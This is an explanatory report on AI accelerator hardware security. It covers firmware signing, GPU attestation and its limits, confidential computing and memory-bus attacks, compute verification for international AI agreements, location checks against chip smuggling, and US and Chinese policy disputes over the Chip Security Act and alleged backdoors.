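An LMS key consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice may let an attacker forge a signature. The maker therefore has to track which ones it has used. If it restores its signing system from a backup, the system may have no record of the keys used since that backup was made. Makers sign firmware rarely enough that 32,768 signatures should be plenty. LMS depends only on the strength of a hash function, while ML-DSA depends on newer mathematics. A chip that can check both kinds of signature is better prepared if someone finds a weakness in one of them.

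NSA requires US national security systems to use methods from a list called CNSA 2.0. For firmware signing, the list includes LMS, XMSS (which is similar to LMS) and ML-DSA-87. In a schedule published in 2022, NSA told makers to start switching at once, to prefer the new methods by 2025 and to use only those by 2030. New equipment for these systems must comply from January 1, 2027, unless NSA makes an exception. For other federal systems, NIST's 2024 draft plan would end the use of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

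Caliptra is largely ready for this change. Its current permanent code checks an elliptic-curve signature and either an LMS or an ML-DSA signature, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. In version 1.1, the LMS check was optional. ABI Research reports that a newer release includes a circuit for ML-DSA-87 with protection against side-channel attacks.

The Hopper and Blackwell start sequence in the Linux kernel documentation uses RSA-3072, which NSA's previous algorithm list allowed but CNSA 2.0 does not. If the permanent code in those GPUs can check only this kind of signature, no update can change that. NVIDIA could have the driver check a quantum-resistant signature before passing the firmware to the GPU. This would protect against a tampered download, but an attacker who controlled the server could skip the driver's check and send the GPU a forged file. A separate root-of-trust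 chip that guards the board's memory would not help either, because this firmware reaches the GPU through the server's memory.

A government that buys accelerators in 2027 and expects to keep them into the 2030s should ask which signatures the chips' permanent code can check, and have the answer written into the contract.

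## What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation shows which firmware a chip is running through a signed report that a remote verifier checks. Secure boot stops a chip from running firmware that its maker did not sign, but it does not show anyone else which signed version is running. A valid attestation report is good evidence of which firmware a genuine chip has loaded. It is much weaker evidence that the chip is safe to rely on, because a chip with flawed firmware or altered circuits can also produce a valid report.

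### How a GPU identifies itself

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how attestation operates on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA has published few details, so they intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU and compared them with NVIDIA's patents. In outline, the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the GPU and asks for a report.
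3. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 records containing hashes of its firmware and configuration, and the version numbers of its driver and of the startup firmware on its board.
4. The verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes NVIDIA has published for those versions.

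The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Without it, someone could record a good report in January, load flawed firmware in February and keep sending the January report.

Each GPU's identity comes from a unique secret Device Identity Key, which the factory burns into the chip's fuses. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it calculates from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

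This arrangement limits the damage if a flaw in one firmware version lets an attacker copy the attestation key. When NVIDIA fixes the flaw, the firmware's hash changes, and if that hash is used to calculate the key, the GPU calculates a new one. The stolen key can still sign reports about the old version, so verifiers also have to stop accepting that version. If the attacker got the fused secret, no update would help, and NVIDIA would have to revoke the chip's certificate.

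The chain has five certificates, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate, on which trust in the other four depends. The driver supplies three of them, including the root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's.

### NVIDIA's role in the check

NVIDIA issues the certificates that identify its GPUs and runs the service that verifiers use to check whether those certificates have been revoked. NVIDIA also generates the reference values when it builds each release of the driver and startup firmware, and keeps them in its repository. Anyone can query that repository, according to the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body.

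Customers can compare the hashes themselves or send the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Through this service, NVIDIA collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity, which a military user might prefer not to disclose. Intel's verification service forwards NVIDIA GPU evidence to NVIDIA and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, so it does not give the customer an independent check of the GPU.

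A government could keep its own shorter list of reference values, containing only the firmware versions that a laboratory it trusts has reviewed. To do this properly, the laboratory would need to know what each hash covers. One customer changed NVIDIA's driver, loaded it, and was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU measures its startup firmware, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads onto it, but not the driver. The driver runs on the CPU, so the verifier needs separate evidence from the CPU to know that nobody has changed it. The customer also asked how to reproduce the hashes without getting them from a GPU, but the reply did not say.

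### Two unsafe GPUs that pass

Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in NVIDIA's newest GPU firmware that lets one customer read another's data, and NVIDIA has not fixed it yet. If a verifier requests a report from a GPU with this firmware, the certificates will be valid because the GPU is genuine, and the hashes will match because it has loaded exactly what NVIDIA released. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that an attestation result contains, including whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. All of these entries would look normal, because none of them covers known flaws.

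A verifier who knows about the flaw can reject the firmware by its version number, which the result includes. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate for that version's reference values. But until there is a fix, rejecting the newest version may mean turning the GPUs off or going back to an older version with different flaws.

A fix can take months. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD's server processors that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, they disclosed it to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its security guidance in April 2026. During those eight months, customers could check every report correctly and still not know that a host might have forged it.

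Suppose the firmware is sound, but a saboteur at the factory added a hardware Trojan that can remove the barrier between customers' data. The chip passes its factory tests, so it gets an identity key and a certificate like any other. It loads the correct firmware and reports the correct hashes. The added gates do not affect the hashes, because the GPU can hash only data it can read, such as files and fuse settings. If the saboteur altered the security processor instead, the chip could report the expected hashes no matter what firmware it had loaded.

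| Part of the result | Firmware that doesn't match | Flaw found last week | Altered silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature and nonce correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure boot on, debugging off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashes match the reference values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overall result | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Attestation can also reject a genuine chip that works normally. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels. NVIDIA warned that this changes the hashes, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation with certain driver versions. A verifier therefore has to find out why a GPU failed before concluding that somebody tampered with it.

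### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing hides a customer's data from the server's operator. The customer sends secrets to a machine only after it passes attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server with its own encrypted memory. The CPU holds the encryption key, and the operator never gets it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPU. The system encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs that work together. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. This is meant to protect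 the model's weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers while the machine processes them.

The GPU has to decrypt data to do arithmetic on it. Gu and colleagues explain that data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted while the GPU uses it. A firewall blocks the rest of the server from accessing that memory, and the memory stacks are inside the GPU's package, where they are hard to reach physically.

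To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control area from the server. About 8 percent of them returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 locations did with it on. That is a large improvement, but NVIDIA has not published what those locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

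They also found that some information about the commands passing between the CPU and the GPU was unencrypted. Someone who controlled the server could see it, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They could not reach a conclusion about one of the six routes that data can take, the one that applications use through NVIDIA's CUDA software, because the software is closed-source.

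The declared threat model allows the attacker to control the server's operating system and management controller, install GPU firmware, intercept traffic to the GPU, and move GPUs from one customer to another. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside. Customers also have to trust NVIDIA, so confidential computing is little help to a government that suspects the company itself.

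### Cheap attacks through the server's memory

A server's main memory is on removable modules, which makes it easier to reach than a GPU's memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that place a small device between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Published | Cost of the device | Memory type | What it put in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | About $50 | DDR4, the older type | Protection of data on Intel and AMD servers |
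| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the current type | Secrecy of data and of the keys that sign attestation reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Protection of data on Intel and AMD servers, and the truth of Intel's attestation reports |

All of these attacks require some physical access. The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) requires control of the server's software and a single visit to install a device, which takes minutes. Technicians, contractors and people who handle equipment in transit might all have the necessary access, and a government might compel a cloud company to provide it. Once the device is installed, a malicious virtual machine on an Intel server could pass attestation as a trusted one. Earlier attacks on DDR5 could only observe the memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down to do it (The Hacker News, *New DDRop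 Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

These attacks target CPUs, but they matter for accelerators because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail researchers used stolen CPU keys to run AI workloads unprotected while the machine still appeared protected. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU attestation reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker could present a valid report from a genuine GPU elsewhere.

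The chipmakers mostly replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

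The replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. But many customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud company, whose staff can physically access the server.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the 2025 attacks exploit the way the CPU encrypts memory, so fixing the weakness requires new hardware. It adds that a well-guarded data center is much harder to attack, because somebody has to get in and install the device. AMD is starting to build physical protection into some of its chips. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes protection for the back of the chip, which could make the die harder to probe but would probably not stop a device placed on the memory connection outside the chip.

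### Four claims about a chip

When somebody says that an accelerator "passed attestation", they could mean any of four things, and the evidence for them is very different.

| Claim | Does attestation support it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | Yes, if its keys are still secret | Physical protection, honest key handling by the maker, and a link between the report and the machine doing the work |
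| It loaded this firmware | Yes, if the root of trust is sound | Review of the permanent code and inspection of the silicon |
| The firmware does only what it should | No | Source code review, reproducible builds, testing and proofs |
| The chip is running the declared workload | Only partly, and only with evidence from the CPU | Records of the work, repeated computations and monitoring from outside |

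An attestation report can show that a genuine chip produced it without showing that the customer is connected to that chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the two together, and with all seven a customer could verify a legitimate server but send encrypted data to a malicious one. This also matters for exported chips, because one popular method of checking their location relies on the GPU proving its identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

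Remote attestation provides good evidence of which firmware the chip loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to take over the running firmware, the GPU may still report the hash of the original file. Requesting a new report every minute would not necessarily help, since each one could contain the same hash.

Attestation makes other evidence about firmware more useful, though it cannot show that the firmware is harmless. If a laboratory spends six months reviewing one firmware version, attestation lets a government check that thousands of GPUs are running that version. Without attestation, the government would have to rely on the version number that the server's software reports.

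The GPU's report covers firmware and settings, not the AI model or the program using it. A CPU can add a hash of the software that started in the virtual machine. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes also attesting to properties of large AI models and of the operations performed on them. The proposal assumes that the H100 and the CPU work as described, and it excludes physical attacks. Even if those assumptions hold, the owner can do something different on another chip that no one has asked to attest.

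### Checking workloads from outside the chip

Governments might one day agree to limit certain AI training runs, and each would then want to check that the others' data centers were doing only the work they had declared. Researchers have looked for ways to check this that rely less on the accelerator's own reports.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips have been doing and an inspector checks the records. The aim is to show that too little computing time is left over for a violation. For example, 10,000 accelerators running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector can verify work that used 6.9 million, only 300,000 are unexplained, which is too few to hide a training run that needs 2 million.

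Better algorithms could undermine this calculation. If the same training run needed only 200,000 chip-hours, it would fit in the gap. A developer might also spread the run across several data centers and hide a small part in each.

The inspector can check that a record is true by repeating some of the computation and comparing the results. This requires a data center that both sides, who may be rivals, trust not to leak the model's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as difficult.

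The inspector also needs to know that the declared data matches what the chips handled. One way to check is to copy or sample the data passing through the chips' connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares places to put these taps. Tapping the links between a chip and its memory would reveal the most, but they carry terabytes a second inside a tightly packed device, so adding a tap there would be very hard. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and use more open designs, so tapping them is more practical but reveals less about what each chip is doing.

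*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor to each AI device. The processor would produce verifiable receipts of what data the device processed and how, and combine them into a general statement, so the inspector would not have to see the data. This could give more detailed evidence than a tap between servers, but both sides would have to trust the new processor, whose silicon could also be altered during design or manufacture.

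*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device meant to avoid that problem. The device sits where traffic enters and leaves the data center and hashes all of it. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where someone can repeat the computation. The operator can't substitute different data, because its hash wouldn't match.

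The two sides do not need to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, let the operator see everything sent to the inspector and check that it contains only correct hashes. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic where an operator could hide a message, such as unused choices in the packet headers and the exact timing of packets. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers used for this rewriting, so neither can choose them.

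The inspector can check a random sample of records, as with chips, rather than all of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of catching the false reporting, however much traffic there was. If only one record in a million were false, the same chance would require about 3.2 million checks.

The proposal is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Using it would be harder, because the operator would have to store all the hashed data for as long as inspectors might ask for it, and somebody would have to watch the building for hidden radio links and people carrying storage drives out. Repeating an AI computation does not always give exactly the same output, so a dishonest operator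 could also try to hide information in the small differences.

The device makes it harder to get the results of a secret workload out, but it doesn't directly stop anyone from running one. It works best when the results are large. The weights of a big new model may be hundreds of gigabytes, which would be hard to hide in monitored traffic, while the answer to a military question might fit in one sentence.

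## Relying on chips across borders

A government can find out whether an exported accelerator has ended up in China by knowing roughly where the chip is, without knowing what it is computing. Most proposals estimate the chip's location by measuring how quickly it replies to a message over the internet. They don't rely on GPS because, as Transformer explains, its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data center.

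### Locating a chip by its response time

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed this method for accelerators. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number to sign and return, as in attestation.

If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the signal has gone to the chip and back in that time. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the landmark, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in glass fiber moves at about two thirds of *c*, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the whole route is fiber.

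Suppose a company in Singapore buys a GPU and secretly sends it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, or 26 through fiber. A valid reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. Landmarks have to be much closer to the chip when a border is nearby. Taiwan is about 130 km from the Chinese mainland at the narrowest point, and light can cross that distance and return in less than a millisecond.

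The owner can delay a reply or lengthen its route by sending the traffic through another computer, but both only make the chip look farther away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes more than 133 milliseconds cannot rule out any location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat such a wide range of possible places as a warning sign. It would not be proof, since a congested network also slows replies.

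The speed of light sets a firm limit on how far away a chip can be for a given signal delay, but the limit is often very loose because internet traffic rarely takes a straight path. Researchers tighten it by measuring delays between landmarks to estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time. This tighter estimate is easier to cheat. If a delay of 10 milliseconds usually means a distance of 700 km, a chip at the end of a perfectly straight 1,000 km fiber will look 300 km closer than it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists private fiber and taking control of a landmark among the ways to evade the check.

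The time the chip takes to sign also increases the limit, by 750 km if signing takes 5 milliseconds. Timing an unsigned reply wouldn't solve this, because any nearby computer could send one.

### Why the key must stay secret

If the owner copied the chip's key, they could move the GPU to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to sign the replies. The landmark would measure the distance to that computer, so the GPU would still appear to be in Singapore.

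James Petrie, a chip security specialist interviewed by AI Frontiers, says NVIDIA's public documents place the key on the die, where it is very small and hard to remove. But NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and a smuggler can keep a chip in a laboratory for months. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names focused ion beams and laser microscopes as tools that might extract the key. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 5,000 GPUs would have to extract 5,000 keys. A firmware flaw that leaked keys would be much worse, because the same attack would work on every chip.

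Tee and Happel propose recognizing a GPU by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes the GPU's many processors race to increase a counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a number that changes the conditions of the race, so the owner cannot reuse an old result. On 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

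Each run took about 2.9 seconds, a serious problem for a method that depends on milliseconds. An owner who made the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip up to 4,350 km. The maker would also have to record each chip's answers before selling it. Recording answers to a different challenge for every day of five years, eight times each as in the experiment, would take nearly 12 hours per GPU. Tee and Happel add that someone still has to test whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, temperature changes and years of use.

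### Tests on NVIDIA chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that somebody has built a rudimentary response-time check for the H100. According to Transformer, that demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that landmarks don't need special buildings or equipment.

A test on the newer B200 gives a better idea of the accuracy. Researchers timed signals between the server and 169 public measuring stations, placed it within 44 km of its expected data center, and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, though the server's operator was presumably not trying to deceive the researchers.

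Other research has located ordinary computers about as well. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document with the same title as the IAPS report, cites accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and similar results with 450 in the United States. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which is designed to work even if some participants are dishonest, also came within 100 km over much of the area it covered. Results may be worse elsewhere because delays depend on local routes and congestion.

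The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes NVIDIA's own tracking tool, optional software that measures the delay between a customer's GPUs and NVIDIA's servers to work out which country the GPUs are in. A smuggler could avoid being tracked by not installing it. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

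### Chips that stop answering

A mandatory check would be harder to ignore, but a smuggler could still keep the GPUs on a private network that no landmark can reach. The check could then show only that the chips had stopped responding.

A chip's failure to respond is stronger evidence of diversion when the normal failure rate is known. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a buyer with 10,000 GPUs should lose about 45 a year. If 2,000 stop responding, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, has a strong reason to investigate. But a buyer who diverts 20 a year could plausibly blame ordinary failures.

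The check doesn't work during shipping and storage either, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A register of chips would help. If every GPU had to answer a landmark within, say, 90 days of export, a shipment that never reached its buyer would show up as a group of missing chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

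Inspectors then have to confirm what the data suggests, and smugglers have prepared for them too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with Supermicro had sent servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment runs and, ideally, verify each sampled chip's identity cryptographically.

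They also suggest that BIS pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake GPU, which few embassies are likely to have now.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the location firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, AI Frontiers mentions one scheme that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. CSET considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

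### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version unanimously in March 2026. In late 2026, congressional leaders negotiated over adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years.

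Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

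The requirements have changed along the way:

| Text | Main requirement | Deadline after enactment | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 | Chips must have a way to verify their location before export | 180 days | Any technique that is feasible when the law takes effect |
| House committee text of March 2026 | A mechanism must enable reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable | One year | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits |
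| Defense bill of December 2026 | Businesses must meet new requirements to track their chips | Not in the first news reports | Not in the first news reports |

The 2025 bill would require the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to mandate location verification and then study whether chips need additional security mechanisms. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains that companies would choose the verification method and that the department could later require secondary mechanisms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

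The committee text is still a mandate, but a much more flexible one. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reads it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as offering about four options, with Commerce deciding which one applies. If Commerce accepted audits, a maker could comply without changing its chips. Rehman also points out that the word "periodic" creates a practical problem, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Visits should therefore be random or at very short notice.

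*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the December measure as new requirements for businesses, which suggests that Congress kept a mandate rather than settling for a study. How strict the mandate is will depend heavily on what Commerce accepts as proof. CSET recommends letting companies try several methods at first, then requiring the best ones after a test period.

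### What NVIDIA can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked the House committee for a full technical review before any legislation.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, NVIDIA representatives told Foster during technical discussions that the company could do what the bill required. Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

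Foster wants the bill to pass, so the account would be weak evidence on its own. But NVIDIA's software already works out a chip's country from response times, so it is hard to believe that the basic method is infeasible. The association has a stronger case if "untested" refers to determined cheating, because nobody has published a large trial in which owners with money and laboratories tried to fake their chips' locations.

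NVIDIA announced tighter safeguards on exports on November 30, 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company said it was working with Congress and the Trump administration. A voluntary program can start sooner than a legal requirement, but NVIDIA can change it later, and the company earns money from the sales it is supposed to police. CSET recommends that an outside organization certified by BIS operate the landmarks to avoid this conflict of interest.

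### Do location checks make chips less secure?

Some critics think tracking would not work, and some think it would be dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because the chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. It also argues that a location means little without context.

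The number of chips is not much of an obstacle. Checking a million chips once a day means about 12 checks a second. Even if ten landmarks each sent 20 messages per check, the whole network would carry about 2,300 messages a second, which a few ordinary servers could easily handle.

The point about context is better, because a Chinese company can rent a GPU over the internet. If the GPU is in Singapore, it will pass every location check. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defense bill deals with this separately, by making Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

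In a simple response-time check, the chip's reply to a landmark contains a signature and reveals nothing about the customer's data. AI Frontiers mentions critics who compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, but that 1990s US government proposal would have let officials read encrypted communications, so the comparison doesn't fit this kind of check.

The checks could still add weaknesses. They require new firmware, which can have flaws. Some data centers would have to open an outside connection they don't have now. The register of chips might be the biggest risk, because anyone who stole it would have a list of the world's most important AI clusters and their owners. Most of these problems can be reduced. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, points out that isolated data centers could use on-site audits, which require no connection.

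Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* goes too far in describing the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches. The clause it quotes provides only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. This stops Commerce from using the act to demand a kill switch, but NVIDIA could still build one voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law.

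Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and somebody would verify the license before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licenses could use them as a kill switch by refusing to renew them.

Supporters also say that existing functions suffice, which is mostly true if the owner is honest. The GPU already has a key and can sign a random number. But Avellar and Grunewald expect makers to update the firmware, store the keys securely and add a small interface for answering landmarks. The GPU also can't use the internet directly, so software on the CPU has to relay its messages.

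Existing functions provide weaker assurance against a hostile owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware as probably not secure enough for this kind of use. An owner might therefore reinstall a version with a known flaw and use that flaw to attack the location check. Location checks on current chips are a reasonable way to flag possible smuggling and make it riskier, but a government should not treat a passed check as proof of location when the owner has a state's resources.

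### The view from China

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the regulator raised "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

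NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued against both. The regulator published no test results, firmware analysis or example of an H20 with either. Its reference to American experts may come from the debate over the Chip Security Act two months earlier, when the bill's sponsors said tracking technology already existed. But a chip's ability to support a location check is not evidence that the H20 secretly performed one.

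A Chinese buyer can't verify NVIDIA's denial without the firmware's source code, and a later update could make the denial untrue. The buyer can reduce the risk by keeping the GPUs off the internet and recording all traffic that leaves the building. The recordings would probably reveal a chip that regularly reported its location, but not a shutdown function that waited for a particular date.

The buyers had some reason to be suspicious of the supply chain. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relays a Reuters report from August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of servers they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were separate objects, and nothing in the report implicates the chips. But someone in China who found a tracker with a server might reasonably wonder whether anything else was hidden in it.

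NVIDIA's release of location software four months later was consistent with its denial, since customers choose whether to install it and know what it does. A legal requirement would remove that choice. According to Transformer, NVIDIA is concerned that foreign customers will not distinguish tracking from backdoors and will buy from someone else.

China's government then restricted purchases. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers could use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

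It's hard to say how much of this was about security. A government that wants to build up Huawei and Cambricon has a reason to restrict NVIDIA whether or not it believes the backdoor exists. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement documents in 2026, and they suggest that many public buyers still wanted NVIDIA's processors. Either those buyers did not take the accusation very seriously, or they thought the performance was worth the risk.

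### Chinese chips in American systems

The United States also restricts chips by origin. Starting in December 2027, a 2022 law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC or the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. SMIC manufactures accelerators for Huawei, so the ban should cover those too. A 2018 law already bars agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

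The House added a narrower limit to its version of the defense bill in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), it would stop the Pentagon from buying non-commercial chips made in China on silicon carbide wafers. Silicon carbide handles high voltages well, so it is useful in power equipment, not for AI arithmetic. AI servers need power equipment too, but the limit would not cover the ordinary power supplies that most servers use, because it applies only to non-commercial chips.

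Neither country's rules require anyone to find a backdoor, so they are easy to apply. An official only has to establish who made a chip. The rules also make sense because an inspection can prove little about a modern accelerator whose maker is under suspicion. Their weakness is that they treat domestic chips as safe without evidence.

American agencies also lose little by avoiding Huawei's accelerators, since NVIDIA's are faster, but a Chinese agency that gives up NVIDIA's has to accept slower chips or buy more of them.

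### What two rivals could accept

If the United States and China want to limit certain AI training runs and check each other's compliance, each will need evidence about chips that the other owns and often designed. Buying only domestic chips does not provide that evidence. A report signed with Huawei's keys would not reassure Washington about a data center in Guizhou, and Beijing would have the same doubt about a report from Texas signed with NVIDIA's keys. Each would also worry that the other's monitoring equipment might be used to steal its models or turn off its machines.

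*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a separate processor. Both countries might accept it if both could examine it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version called FlexHEG, in which the processor sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and handles enforcement. Both governments could read the complete design and firmware, and either could propose changes before manufacture.

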